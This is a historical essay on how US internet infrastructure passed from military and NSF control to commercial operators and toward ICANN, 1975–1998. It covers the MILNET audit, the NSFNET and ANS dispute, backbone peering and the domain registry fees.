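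ARPA had no legal authority to run a communications service, so some other body had to do this work, and Fidler and Russell are right that the network depended on it. But they do not show that only DCA could have done it. Telenet's staff also leased lines, billed customers and dealt with AT&T.

### What the auditors found

The military side proved harder to manage. The Defense Department's inspector general audited MILNET between August 1988 and July 1989 and published the findings in July 1990 as *Defense Data Network*. The report found that 81 percent of the department's computers that needed unclassified data links were not on the network. DCA had connected 1,346 host computers, and another 5,964 were waiting.

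These figures partly reflect success, because demand had grown much faster than planned and DCA had connected almost three times the 488 hosts provided for in the 1982 plan. But the unclassified network was also at least three years late, and the estimated cost of the whole Defense Data Network for fiscal years 1982 to 1992 had risen from $421 million to $1.039 billion.

The auditors blamed management for much of this. DCA had not kept its plan up to date as the program changed, the responsible assistant secretary had not supervised the program effectively, and the program manager did not have enough authority for the job. As a result, the Army wasted $170,750 a year on one system's 19 leased lines, which the network had already replaced, and DCA paid for 17 other lines to computers that never joined.

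Military features, including encryption and priority levels for urgent traffic, were part of the reason the department wanted its own network, and the auditors found that they accounted for about 35 percent of the cost. The security plan called for encrypting all of the backbone, but less than 5 percent of MILNET's portion in the continental United States had encryption. In 1988 DCA had compared MILNET with a commercial service and decided that leasing was not cost-effective, but it had required bidders to include the military features. The auditors doubted that the department needed all of these features and asked for a new comparison.

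Defense officials disputed several of the recommendations, including one to send the program to a higher-level acquisition committee, saying that an existing panel already oversaw it. The audit does not show whether a separate network was a mistake, since the auditors did not estimate what it would have cost to keep everyone on the ARPANET. It suggests, though, that the department paid heavily for the separation. The researchers bore little of that cost and could stay on the ARPANET until a civilian network was ready for them.

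### Moving the researchers to civilian networks

The civilian alternative started on the ARPANET itself. In 1985 NSF and ARPA signed a memorandum that let NSF's supercomputer centers and selected researchers use the ARPANET, according to the National Research Council. NSF began its own backbone, NSFNET, the next year. During 1986 and 1987, more than a dozen regional networks formed to connect universities to it. Congestion on the first version soon led to an upgrade, and from 1988 NSFNET's lines carried 1.5 million bits per second, about 27 times as much as the ARPANET's.

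Merit Network's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) explains that the new backbone had 13 sites and that a university normally reached it through a regional network. To leave the ARPANET, a research site therefore needed a regional network nearby. Its computers already used TCP/IP, which worked the same way over either backbone. DCA had forced the sites to convert to TCP/IP in 1983, partly to make the military split possible, and the conversion also made it easier for the researchers to leave.

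ARPA took its first steps toward dismantling the ARPANET in April 1988 and announced that it would finish within three years. Mark Pullen, a program manager at ARPA, was in charge. New England was the last part of the continental United States without a regional network, even though it had some of the ARPANET's oldest sites. Harvard, MIT and Boston University then created NEARNET. Once it was running, Pullen told the last few sites to get their service from NEARNET, and when they had done so ARPA shut the ARPANET down. This account comes from Alex McKenzie, formerly of BBN (McKenzie 2020, in *Question*).

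Pullen's announcement had shocked people, including some who worked on NSFNET. The ARPANET had been the internet's leading service as late as 1987, and they worried about running an internet without it. One of them, Guy (2020), recalls in *Question* a joke about "Pullen pullin' the plug" and that the shutdown was a "non-event." By then the users had already left, so there was little to disrupt. ARPA had not needed to find a buyer or negotiate a handover, tasks that had taken up much of the years before 1975.

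The ARPANET was retired so quietly that nobody seems to have recorded the date officially. In 2020, someone at the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's development, looked for a reliable source. According to *Question*, they found only articles that gave February or July 1990 and mostly seemed to repeat one another.

### Dropping the federal sponsor

One ARPANET rule outlasted the network. Since 1975 DCA had required outside organizations to find a federal sponsor before they could connect, and a similar requirement still applied to other networks that wanted to join the internet. This made some sense while the Defense Department owned the backbone, but by 1990 the internet had hundreds of networks, many of them with no ties to the US government.

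In August 1990 the Internet Activities Board, which Cerf then chaired, proposed dropping the requirement that a federal agency vouch for a network before it could register as connected. The proposal appeared in RFC 1174, one of the numbered memos, called Requests for Comments, in which internet engineers publish standards and proposals. It did not give anyone the right to use the government's own lines, and NSF still kept most commercial traffic off its backbone.

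## Replacing the public backbone with commercial ones, 1985 to 1995

NSF first tried to connect its researchers through the ARPANET. In 1985 it gave ARPA $4 million to add 40 colleges and universities, but DCA's bureaucracy was so slow that the last equipment did not arrive until 1990, when ARPA was already closing the network. Some sites had a switch installed and removed in the same week. Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, gives this account in *NSFNET*, Merit's final report on its work for NSF.

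By 1990 NSF had a much faster backbone of its own. Five years later commercial backbones had replaced it, after a public fight over whether NSF had secretly given one contractor a monopoly.

### How NSFNET worked

Dennis Jennings came from University College Dublin in 1985 to lead the program and made the main design choices. NSF had wanted a network to link scientists to its supercomputers, but Jennings decided it should be a general-purpose network and use TCP/IP. He also gave it three levels: campus networks, regional networks and the national backbone. A message from a campus in Nebraska to one in New York State went first to MIDnet, the regional network in Lincoln, then across the backbone to NYSERNet, which delivered it.

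NSF paid for the backbone, but its grants covered only part of the cost of building the regional networks, so universities, states and companies had to pay the rest. NSF also encouraged the regional networks to sign up commercial customers, hoping that a larger network would cost everyone less.

The first backbone was overloaded by 1987, and NSF invited bids to run a faster one. *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (Kesan and Shah 2001), a critical law review article supported by an NSF grant, traces what followed. NSF received six proposals and rejected three on technical grounds. The other three were priced at $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. NSF chose the $14 million bid, although it did not have the highest technical score.

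Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities that had run a network in the state since 1972, won the bidding. It could bid low because others shared the cost. IBM offered $10 million in equipment and services, the State of Michigan offered $5 million, and MCI, a long-distance telephone company, cut about $5 million from the price of its lines. Merit managed the network, IBM built the switches and MCI supplied the circuits. IBM wanted experience with TCP/IP, which most campuses used by then, and MCI wanted to become known for carrying data as well as voice.

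The new backbone opened in July 1988 and had to grow constantly. In 1991, Merit and IBM began moving it to lines thirty times as fast. It connected 217 networks when it opened and 50,766 networks in 93 countries when it closed. The cost to NSF rose from the original $14 million over five years to $57.9 million over seven and a half.

### What the acceptable use policy allowed

NSF's acceptable use policy limited the backbone to traffic that supported research and education. Lexis, which sells access to legal databases, could serve law students over the backbone but not Apple's lawyers, because their use was commercial. Switches could not detect the purpose of traffic, so NSF relied on users' honesty.

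An early exception came in 1988, when Vinton Cerf persuaded the government to let MCI Mail, a commercial email service, connect to the internet as an experiment. CompuServe and Sprint soon got similar permission. The argument was that researchers would benefit if they could write to more people, and it would have justified connecting almost any company.

The rules for other networks were more restrictive. Wolff explained them at a March 1992 hearing, and the testimony is collected in the House Subcommittee on Science's *Management of NSF Network* (1992). A commercial carrier's customer could use the backbone to exchange research traffic with a university, but the carrier needed its own lines to connect its paying customers to each other.

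In practice the policy mainly deterred people who worried about breaking it. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, told the House Subcommittee on Science that electronic mail users could do business over the network with impunity because their mail was private. A publisher that wanted to sell journals openly could not hide this way, and many such firms stayed off the network. Ellen Hoffman of Merit describes a different problem for the regional networks in *NSFNET*. If 30 Michigan colleges already shared a network and Ford wanted to join, it was unclear whether the network had to build a second one for Ford.

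### Commercial backbones and the CIX

The ban created customers for networks without it, and Kesan and Shah write that NSF expected its policy to encourage private backbones. The ban was not the only reason commercial networks emerged, since Wolff pointed out that UUNET, one of the main commercial carriers, was older than NSFNET. Two founders of NYSERNet started Performance Systems International (PSI) in 1989 partly because a nonprofit could not raise the venture capital needed for new services.

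A separate commercial backbone was of limited use if its customers could reach only each other. So in February 1991, PSI, UUNET and the California network CERFnet agreed to exchange traffic at a shared connection point, the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX). Each member paid the same fixed fee and accepted traffic of any kind from the others. A year later the CIX had seven members, including Sprint, and any member's customers could reach more than 3,000 companies.

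The private carriers could now exchange commercial traffic without the public backbone, but the CIX did not connect to the regional networks through NSF's gateways. Most universities were on the other side of those gateways, and one company already had the right to send commercial traffic through them.

### How ANS got its position

In June 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI told NSF that they were forming a nonprofit corporation, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), to run the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. Wolff agreed on September 10. In his letter he also allowed ANS to connect new users to the backbone, "including commercial users." The partners announced ANS within a week, but neither they nor NSF made this permission public.

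The partners had a practical reason to want the change. Al Weis, an IBM research manager who became president of ANS, says in *NSFNET* that nobody had ever built a network at the new speed of 45 million bits per second, and that traffic kept growing. He expected revenue from corporate customers to also pay for a better research network. IBM and MCI gave ANS $4 million at the start and pledged another $1 million each.

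ANS ran a single set of lines and switches as two networks. NSFNET carried research traffic under the acceptable use policy, and ANSNet carried traffic from ANS's other customers. The separation was only in software, so congestion on ANSNet could slow NSFNET.

ANS's charter barred it from selling commercial service, so in May 1991 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE. The subsidiary could send business traffic through NSF's gateways to any regional network that agreed to accept it, and it paid part of its revenue into a fund for the regional networks. It signed its first commercial customer in September. No competitor could sell the same service. When the CIX asked ANS to connect later that year, ANS refused the standard terms. Connecting would have let the CIX members' customers reach the universities on the regional networks too, ending ANS's advantage.

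NSF released its agreements with ANS after a competitor asked for them. William Schrader, PSI's president, dated the release to December 1991, fifteen months after Wolff's letter.

### The 1992 hearing

The House Subcommittee on Science took up the dispute on March 12, 1992. Almost every witness had a stake in it. Schrader competed with ANS. Kapor chaired the CIX and was president of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. Douglas Van Houweling testified for Merit and also chaired ANS.

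Schrader's main charge was that NSF had privatized a federal resource in secret and without bidding. He compared it elsewhere to "giving a federal park to K-mart." Van Houweling replied that ANS had received no government assets. It owned its switches and leased its lines, and NSF was one customer among several. That was true of the equipment, but NSF had also given ANS valuable permission to send commercial traffic through NSF's gateways, without asking what anyone else would offer.

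The value of the permission is less clear. According to Schrader, Dialog, a large database company, bought a commercial connection from ANS but could reach fewer than 5 percent of internet users with it, because few regional networks had signed ANS's agreement. Dialog then switched to an ordinary connection for research and education traffic. Schrader gave this as an example of ANS's sharp practice, but it also suggests that the exclusive right had brought ANS little business by then.

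Kapor was milder, calling the arrangement "well-intentioned" but saying it distorted the market, and he wanted NSF to end it quickly. NSF planned to extend Merit's agreement by up to 18 months beyond November 1992, which would have given ANS more time as the only seller. Schrader estimated that the extension was worth up to $15 million to ANS.

Van Houweling said that Merit and its partners had spent more than four dollars for every dollar from NSF. Schrader answered that IBM had valued its equipment at about $100,000 a site when commercial switches cost $25,000. According to Kesan and Shah, the independent reporter Gordon Cook found from ANS's tax filings that it had put in at most 4 percent more than the government. On a stricter reading, ANS had made a profit. Cook was testing a different claim, that ANS paid twice as much as NSF, so his figures do not directly refute Van Houweling's.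 But Van Houweling's ratio is probably too high, because the partners themselves set the value of much of what they contributed.

NSF's best defense was the network's performance. Wolff told the subcommittee that monthly traffic had grown more than fiftyfold since August 1988 while the five-year cost had only doubled, to $28 million. An outside panel had rated Merit's work excellent. The faster backbone supported this defense less well. Schrader complained that NSF had paid in full for 15 months while fewer than half of the backbone's sites worked beyond test mode, and *NSFNET* acknowledges that the engineers had trouble almost from the start. They installed the last site in November 1991 and were still moving traffic to the faster backbone at the time of the hearing.

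Schrader also objected to overlapping roles. Van Houweling was Merit's chairman when it hired ANS, whose board he also chaired. Executives from IBM and MCI sat on a committee that advised federal agencies on networking, and no private carrier did. Neither Van Houweling nor Wolff answered this objection in their prepared testimony, though Wolff said NSF had special arrangements with Merit to check that ANS's private traffic did not slow the research network.

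Others defended NSF on principle. Michael Roberts of EDUCOM, a group of universities, argued that no federal agency had a duty to guarantee private firms a place in a market. Representative Bob Traxler thought NSFNET had created commercial opportunities rather than blocked them. His subcommittee controlled NSF's budget, and he represented Michigan, Merit's home state.

The regional networks' association, FARNET, had members on both sides, including ANS and PSI. It praised NSF's management but asked Congress to remove the acceptable use policy. Its president, Eric Hood, compared the policy to keeping two telephones on every desk, one for educational calls and one for commercial ones.

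### The Inspector General and the 1992 law

After the hearing Congress asked NSF's Inspector General to review the program. The report came out in March 1993. As Kesan and Shah summarize it, the Inspector General found that:

- NSF should have announced the permission to the networking community.
- NSF had kept almost no record of its reasons, so investigators had to reconstruct them from interviews two years later.
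- Nobody had reviewed the decision, whether outside experts, Wolff's superiors or the National Science Board, which governs NSF.
- The original agreement with Merit had not considered commercial use at all.

The report found that opening the network to commercial traffic fitted NSF's policy of connecting more people for the benefit of researchers. NSF accepted the conclusions.

Kesan and Shah go further, arguing that NSF should have put the commercial rights out to bid. Three bidders had met the technical requirements in 1987, and other companies were selling backbone service by the time ANS found its first commercial customer. Their argument is persuasive for 1991, but in September 1990 the market was much smaller, and a contest might have delayed the urgent upgrade. Even without a contest, NSF could have announced the permission at once and made it nonexclusive, and either step would have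 removed much of the grievance.

Wolff had told the subcommittee that NSF's lawyers thought the acceptable use policy was already as liberal as the law allowed. NSF's founding legislation authorized it to support science and education, and the lawyers doubted that it could run a network for anyone else. Rick Boucher, the subcommittee's chairman, introduced a bill to remove the restriction.

Congress passed an amended version in October 1992 as section 4 of the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act, Public Law 102-476. The law let NSF support networks that carried other kinds of traffic, as long as that traffic made the networks more useful for research and education. NSF then rewrote its policy to accept commercial traffic that helped research and education indirectly. Because a larger network was more useful to researchers, most business traffic could meet this test. The law did not require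 NSF to open the backbone, and it did not settle who would own a backbone.

A few months earlier, in June 1992, ANS had relented and connected to the CIX for a trial period, agreeing to carry traffic between the CIX and its own commercial sites. It joined formally in February 1994. Van Houweling later said, in *NSFNET*, that the partners should have communicated better about what they were doing. Wolff still thought commercial use had to come, because it would spread the cost and keep universities from ending up on a separate network.

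### Planning a replacement

By 1992 hardly anyone in government or industry wanted NSF to keep a backbone permanently. A 1989 White House plan called for a move to commercial service, and a bill Senator Al Gore introduced that year called for ending the network once companies could meet researchers' needs. Neither specified how to make the change or which agency was responsible, so NSF worked out the transition.

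The move to commercial backbones started with meetings. About 30 people attended a workshop at Harvard by invitation in March 1990. A second that November was open to the public but cost between $750 and $1,500 to attend, and FARNET held a third in Montana in August 1991. Most attendees represented universities, networks, agencies or telephone companies with an interest in the result.

Wolff and the commercial carriers both favored having NSF give money to universities, which would then choose their own carriers. But the regional networks said at the Montana meeting that they were not ready to buy their own backbone service. Other federal agencies, which relied on NSFNET to reach their researchers, feared that the change would make routes across the internet unstable. NSF put off the idea and in November 1991 published a plan for at least two competing providers.

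The draft request for bids followed in June 1992, several months late, and brought in more than 240 pages of comments. Many companies worried that one or two firms would win everything. NASA's Milo Medin wanted explicit performance requirements for the points where networks would meet and wrote that leaving them out would be "sheer negligence." The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for rules on interconnection to give every carrier a fair chance. A US West official, by contrast, complained that NSF was making industrial policy.

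NSF published the final version on May 6, 1993. It divided the old backbone's work into four parts:

- **Network access points.** These were exchanges where government, research and commercial networks could connect and pass traffic to each other. They followed the model of the CIX and of similar exchanges that federal agencies already ran. Carriers could also connect elsewhere by private agreement.
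- **The routing arbiter.** With several backbones, carriers could end up with conflicting information about how to reach a network, and packets could get lost. The arbiter would keep the routes consistent without carrying any traffic itself. FARNET had argued for separating this job from the supply of lines and giving it to a single organization.
- **A research backbone.** The very high speed Backbone Network Service (vBNS) would connect a small group of researchers whose work needed more capacity than ordinary service offered. NSF would pay for it.
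- **Regional networks.** These would buy their long-distance service from commercial carriers, which would have to reach the access points.

After the change, a message from Nebraska to New York would leave its regional network on whichever carrier that network had chosen. If the regional network at the other end used a different carrier, the two carriers would exchange the message at an access point or over a private connection. No single company would run the backbone, and no agency would have the final say over it.

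The comments led NSF to make one important change to the plan, which allowed more companies to own parts of the new system. NSF would hire separate operators for the access points and leave ordinary backbone service to the market. It did not adopt minimum performance standards for the access points or a general rule on interconnection, despite requests for both. Kesan and Shah still call the procedure sound, because it was open and NSF published its plans before carrying them out. They think NSF learned this from the ANS affair.

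### Closing the public backbone

NSF announced the main awards in February 1994. Sprint got the access point for New York, MFS for Washington, Ameritech for Chicago and Pacific Bell for California. MCI won the contract for the research backbone. NSF had to extend Merit's agreement again so that Merit and ANS could keep the old backbone running during the change.

None of the regional networks met the October 1994 deadline for leaving NSFNET. Over the next six months they moved to commercial carriers, most of them to MCI or Sprint. NSF shut down the NSFNET backbone on April 30, 1995.

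Like the ARPANET, the old backbone stayed open until its users could move to other networks, so the delay did little damage. The regional networks now had to pay carriers for service that NSF had previously bought. The carriers operated the lines and set their own rules, so NSF's acceptable use policy no longer governed ordinary traffic. In August 1996 NSF said it would stop paying for the access points too.

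The change met little public opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was the only public interest group to take part in the redesign, and it favored a competitive market. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility published its own proposals in 1994, after NSF had made its decisions. Senator Daniel Inouye proposed reserving a share of future network capacity for noncommercial use, but the industry attacked the idea and it was not adopted.

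### The missing rule on interconnection

Kesan and Shah mainly criticize NSF for leaving the carriers free to decide whom to connect with and on what terms. They compare the result to a city where one telephone company has 90 percent of the customers and another has 10 percent. If the companies' lines do not connect, everyone will choose the larger one because it reaches more people, but if they do, the smaller one can compete on price and service. Similarly, a new internet carrier that could not exchange traffic with the established ones would have little to offer customers.

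NSF had warnings. In early 1991 Kapor had suggested three ways to require networks to connect with each other: NSF could write it into its contracts, the FCC could order it, or the carriers could sign binding agreements. In 1992 FARNET told Congress that agencies should buy network service only from companies that guaranteed connections to the others. NSF built exchange points where networks could connect, but did not require anyone to use them fairly.

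The commercial backbone had problems within a few years. In 1997 UUNET announced that it would no longer peer, or exchange traffic for free, with networks much smaller than itself. The largest carriers continued to peer with each other but charged smaller ones. They often kept the terms secret and could end a connection at short notice. Level 3, a well-funded newcomer, could not get peering agreements with the major carriers.

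The access points also became congested, as NASA had feared. By 2000 Sprint's backbone ran at 2.5 billion bits per second, while the fastest connection at the access point it managed ran at 45 million. InterNAP, a company that sold routes around the access points, estimated that the access points lost 10 to 40 percent of packets at busy times, though the company stood to gain from a high figure. The large carriers moved their traffic to private connections with each other and left smaller networks with the crowded public ones.

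By 2000 five companies controlled about 80 percent of the backbone. Kesan and Shah list the leading carriers in 1995 and 2000, and most of the changes between the two lists came from companies buying each other:

| Leading backbone in 1995 | Owner in 2000 |
|---|---|
| UUNET | MCI WorldCom |
| ANS | MCI WorldCom |
| MCI | Cable & Wireless |
| Sprint | Sprint |
| BBN | Genuity, formerly GTE's internet business |
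| None | AT&T, which built its own network and bought CERFnet and IBM's |

UUNET charged $875 per megabit of capacity, about twice the price of smaller carriers. Kesan and Shah think the price gap was too large for better service to explain, but they do not measure how much better the service was.

The case against Kesan and Shah starts with Wolff's claim in a 1994 interview that antitrust law would deal with any telephone company that abused its position. American and European authorities did later make MCI sell its internet business before WorldCom could buy the company in 1998, and European regulators opposed WorldCom's attempt to buy Sprint in 2000. An FCC working paper that year by Michael Kende argued that competition among the backbones made an interconnection rule unnecessary. Kesan and Shah reply that Kende offered no evidence of competition. The economist Hal Varian took a middle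 view. He thought the industry naturally tended toward a few carriers and expected regulators to hold the number at about four.

The evidence up to 2001 partly supports the criticism. NSF could have set standards for the access points, as experts had advised, and should have expected the congestion. The market was also concentrated, and the large carriers used their control of connections against smaller ones. It is less clear that a rule would have prevented the concentration, since large networks had other advantages, including lower costs. The redesign did not leave the market worse off than before, because it replaced one dominant backbone with five large ones and ANS no longer had any special right.

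Events after 2001 do not settle the argument. WorldCom, the largest carrier, went bankrupt in 2002 because of accounting fraud, which had little to do with interconnection. Level 3 bought Genuity's network in 2003 and became one of the biggest carriers, so the established companies had not shut out newcomers for good. But Level 3 got in by buying an existing backbone, which Kesan and Shah had called the only route available.

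## Names and addresses: from defense contracts to ICANN, 1969 to 1998

NSF could close its backbone in 1995 because the regional networks left it one at a time, and the old and new carriers ran side by side for months. Control of the root zone, the master list of top-level domains, could not pass gradually like this. Every computer that looks up a name has to start from the same list, so the list needs a single editor at a time.

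In the 1990s thirteen root servers answered these lookups. The "A" server held the master list, and the other twelve copied it every day. If some of them had switched to a different list, the same name could have led to different computers depending on which server answered.

A few groups ran their own lists anyway. By January 1996 AlterNIC and others had root servers with domains such as .med and .xxx, but hardly anyone could reach them, because the software for looking up names came with the official servers' addresses built in. Kesan and Shah cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of systems had ever changed this setting, almost always to install a newer official list.

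The editor of the official list therefore has unusual power. *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (Froomkin 2000), a critical law review article, calls the root a chokepoint. Its editor can add and remove domains, and can also require people to accept certain terms before they get a name. Froomkin doubts that the United States could remove a country's domain as a weapon more than once, because operators abroad would stop copying the American list. Setting terms is the more practical power, and ICANN began to use it soon after its founding.

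Froomkin points out that the internet could work without domain names but not without unique addresses. But the fight was mostly about names, because companies had started to want particular ones.

### Postel's records and SRI's registry

In 1971 each ARPANET site kept its own list of names for the other sites' computers. Peggy Karp of the MITRE Corporation proposed a standard list, and early in 1972 she turned it over to the Network Information Center at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). *The problem of future users* (Malcic, 2016) describes a directory from the center's archives that Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the center, wrote by hand and stapled together in June 1973. It listed which sites were online and whom to telephone at each.

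Jon Postel, then a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, took on the job of assigning protocol numbers, which tell a computer what kind of traffic it is receiving. In May 1972 he wrote, "I propose that there be a czar (me?)" to hand them out. He later moved to the University of Southern California, whose Information Sciences Institute had done this work under Defense Department contracts since 1977. The 1977 date comes from *Department of Commerce* (2000), a legal review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

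Postel's duties grew to include assigning blocks of addresses and deciding which top-level domains should exist. By the end of 1988 people called this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), and the duties became known as the IANA functions. Despite its name, IANA was a few people at USC, including Postel's colleague Joyce Reynolds, paid through defense contracts, rather than a separate organization.

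A single file of every computer's name could not keep up with the network's growth. In 1983 Paul Mockapetris wrote the specifications for the domain name system, which let the keeper of one part of the list delegate smaller parts to others. A university could name its own computers without asking SRI, and only the top of the list still had to be kept centrally. According to Malcic, the system started on December 15, 1984, when SRI's center acquired the master table.

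Postel and Reynolds had set out the first general domains that October, in a policy statement for ARPA and the internet's technical board. They chose .com, .edu, .gov, .mil and .org, which described kinds of organizations and did not favor early sites. In 1985 DCA formally gave USC responsibility for expanding the system. Postel picked who would run each country's domain. From 1986 DCA let some research centers abroad register names themselves, beginning with University College London for Britain.

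By 1994, Postel's brief rules called for the manager of a country's domain to have a decent internet connection, act fairly and have the support of local users. If the users lost confidence in a manager, the parties were to negotiate. Postel took the country codes from an international standard and wrote that IANA was not "in the business of deciding what is and what is not a country." When two people claimed the same name, the registrar's only job was to give each the other's contact details.

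### The registry moves to a company

SRI's center registered names and ran the main root server under a DCA contract. The work was growing fast when its managers briefed DCA in April 1988. SRI International's *In-Progress Review* (1988) counted 5,548 computers on the internet, up from 3,372 a year before, and 506 domains, up from 282. In the last slides, SRI argued against putting the contract out to bid, because a move would be expensive, confuse users and end the center's "neutral" status. SRI wanted DCA to keep it as the only contractor and to set up a military board to make policy.

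SRI wanted to keep the work, but its argument about neutrality was reasonable. It had no products to sell to the people whose names it registered, and commercial self-interest became one of the main complaints about its successor.

In 1990 DCA, which became the Defense Information Systems Agency in 1991, asked for bids to run the Network Information Center. Government Systems Inc. of Chantilly, Virginia, won and subcontracted the whole operation to Network Solutions. *Transition of NIC Services* (Williamson and Nobile 1991) told users that the center would move on October 1, 1991. SRI would stop registrations from September 26 to 30 so that the new operator could copy the master database, and the root server would get a new address. Froomkin writes that Network Solutions began running the center early in 1992, but the company was probably involved from the start, since Williamson and Nobile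 already worked there when they wrote the notice.

By then DCA had concluded that the Defense Department should not pay for the civilian part of this work. A 1991 law had assigned NSF to oversee the government's computer networking. In December 1992 NSF signed a five-year agreement with Network Solutions, starting in January 1993. The company would register civilian names, including those ending in .com, .org and .net, and run the main root server. NSF expected to pay about $1 million a year.

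The agreement also required Network Solutions to follow the internet's published policy, which left decisions about top-level domains to IANA. So after 1993 the company ran the registry with NSF funding, while Postel made the rules with Defense Department funding. Froomkin argues that this kept policy in the hands of people close to the government, and especially the military. The contracts support this, but Froomkin also writes that the government barely used its power and may not have known for a long time that it had this power.

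Postel wanted other backing. In July 1994 he drafted a charter that would have placed IANA under the Internet Society, founded in 1992, but the idea did not attract enough support. That October he and Reynolds wrote that the society and a committee of federal agencies had already chartered IANA. In fact, the society had not chartered IANA, which existed before the society did. Early in 1997, the FCC observed in a policy paper that the government had never specified whether it still had authority over these functions.

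### The right to charge fees

Registration was free for more than two and a half years under the NSF agreement. In March 1995 Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large defense contractor, bought Network Solutions for $3.9 million. Later that year Network Solutions asked NSF for permission to charge, and NSF agreed in an amendment dated September 13. A new name cost $100 for the first two years and $50 a year after that. Network Solutions kept 70 percent, and the rest went into a government fund for improving the internet. In 1998 a federal judge ruled that the fund's share was an illegal tax because Congress had not approved it, but Congress later approved it retroactively.

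The company said that growth had pushed its costs beyond NSF's budget and that users should pay, not taxpayers. Anthony Rutkowski, who served on the team that reviewed the project, supports this, recalling that NSF had always expected the operator to charge eventually and that some of the original bidders had proposed charging at once. Free registration had also let people sign up for tens of thousands of names at a time, and almost every country's registry already charged. Rutkowski was a vice president of Network Solutions by the time he gave this account.

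Others objected to the price and the lack of competition. Ellen and Peter Rony, who wrote a handbook on domain names, called the change the "jackpot amendment." Postel responded that month by calling for several new top-level domains under other operators, to keep prices low and service good. Kesan and Shah argue that NSF should have put the commercial rights out to bid. They see the same favoritism toward an existing contractor in the dispute over ANS.

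The size of the jackpot in the first year depends on how many names there were. Kesan and Shah give more than 1.3 million registrations by June 1996, but this is hard to reconcile with the company's own report for February, which showed fewer than 300,000. On the lower figure, the company's share would have been:

300,000 names × $50 × 70% = $10.5 million a year

That is about ten times what NSF had expected to pay. The actual amount was lower at first because many customers had not yet paid, but the company processed more than 90 percent of new registrations automatically.

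Estimates of the cost come mostly from critics. In a 2002 interview quoted in CircleID's *Ending U.S. Government Amnesia About Its Legacy Internet Registries*, the software entrepreneur John Gilmore said a rival project he had worked with ran its registry for less than 25 cents a name per year. He thought Network Solutions could do it for under a cent. The company's later prices are better evidence. After the Commerce Department made it open registration to competitors in 1999, Network Solutions charged them $9 a year for each name, then $6 from January 2000. These fees covered only the central database, since the competitors dealt with customers themselves. Even so, the drop from $50 suggests the original price was well above cost.

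In March 2000 VeriSign, an internet security company, agreed to buy Network Solutions for $21 billion, more than 5,000 times what SAIC had paid for it five years earlier. VeriSign paid in its own shares near the top of the internet stock boom, so the price was higher than the business was worth. But most of the value came from a registry that Network Solutions had obtained through a government agreement and kept without having to compete for it.

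### The 1997 plan

The registry was worth fighting over because of its fees, and trademarks made any change harder. Network Solutions gave names to whoever asked first and billed them thirty days later, so speculators could register companies' names and try to sell them before paying anything. One of them, Dennis Toeppen, tried to sell panavision.com to the camera company Panavision for $13,000. Companies sued, and Network Solutions protected itself by letting a trademark owner freeze someone else's identical name. It used this policy 166 times in the last five months of 1995 and 745 times in 1996, according to figures GAO reports.

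In May 1996 Postel proposed fifty new registries with three top-level domains each, to compete with Network Solutions. But IANA and the Internet Society, which backed the idea, had no clear legal authority to carry it out. That September they brought in more supporters by forming the International Ad Hoc Committee, which included trademark owners and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

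The committee's final plan, in February 1997, was smaller. It called for seven new top-level domains in a single nonprofit registry. A Swiss-based consortium of competing companies would run the registry and sell the names. Customers could choose among sellers, and no single company would own the list.

Almost every other group disliked some part of the plan. Network Solutions saw the plan as a threat to its control of .com and lobbied against it. Entrepreneurs who had hoped to run their own domains objected to the single registry and its heavy fees. User groups thought the committee had given in to trademark owners, while many trademark owners did not want any new domains. The European Commission complained that the plan was "too US-centric," despite the Swiss headquarters.

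The US government blocked the step on which the plan depended, though it never formally vetoed the plan. In March 1997 a company later called Name.Space asked Network Solutions to add about 530 top-level domains to the root zone and sued when it refused. Network Solutions told the company to ask IANA. IANA replied on April 4 that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create new domains without a consensus of the internet community. In June Network Solutions asked NSF for permission to start taking applications for new domains. NSF refused on June 25 and told it to add none until the government had reviewed its policy.

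This exchange settled who was in charge, at least for the moment. Postel had said he did not have the authority that his published rules assumed, and NSF had used that authority to order Network Solutions, in a letter, not to add the Swiss consortium's seven domains to the root zone. The consortium could still sell names in those domains, but nobody could use the names until the company added them.

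On July 1, 1997, President Bill Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatize the system and to increase competition and international participation. The next day, Commerce asked for public comments on how to do it, starting over instead of adopting the committee's plan. Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, led the group of agencies in charge.

### Postel redirects the root servers

Postel tested the government's authority six months later. On January 28, 1998, he emailed the operators of the root servers that neither Network Solutions nor the US government controlled. These servers copied the root zone from the "A" server, which Network Solutions ran. He asked the operators to copy it from IANA's server instead, and most did.

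Users noticed nothing, because Postel's server held an exact copy of Network Solutions' list. But if the arrangement had lasted, he could have added domains to his copy, and the servers that followed him would then have had a different list from those that still followed the company.

Magaziner told Postel to undo the change, and he did. According to the reporter Gordon Cook, Magaziner said he had warned Postel of criminal charges, though Froomkin cannot see which law would have applied. Postel called the episode a test, and his critics called it an attempt to hijack the internet.

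His email partly supports both readings. He promised that the procedures for changing the root zone would stay the same for now. But he also described the request as a small step toward a time when IANA would edit and publish the root zone itself, so the test was not purely technical. The timing also suggests this, because Magaziner's group published its own proposal two days later and Postel may have known roughly what was in it.

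The episode showed that the operators trusted Postel enough to follow him without a contract, but that he would back down if the government objected. Any new organization would therefore need the support of both Postel and the government.

### From the Green Paper to ICANN

The Commerce Department's proposal, the Green Paper, was a draft regulation with detailed requirements for membership in a new corporation that would manage names and addresses. The department received more than 650 comments. Trademark owners objected, as did registrars and registries outside the United States, and Commerce gave up on issuing a regulation.

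In June 1998 the Commerce Department published a statement of policy, known as the White Paper, which had no legal force. The department said that the government "should end its role in the Internet number and name address system." It invited the private sector to form a nonprofit corporation and promised to make an agreement with it. The corporation should be based in the United States and have an international board with no government officials. It would set policy for addresses, oversee the root servers and decide when to add top-level domains. Commerce hoped that the corporation would be working by October and set September 30, 2000, as the latest date for finishing the transition.

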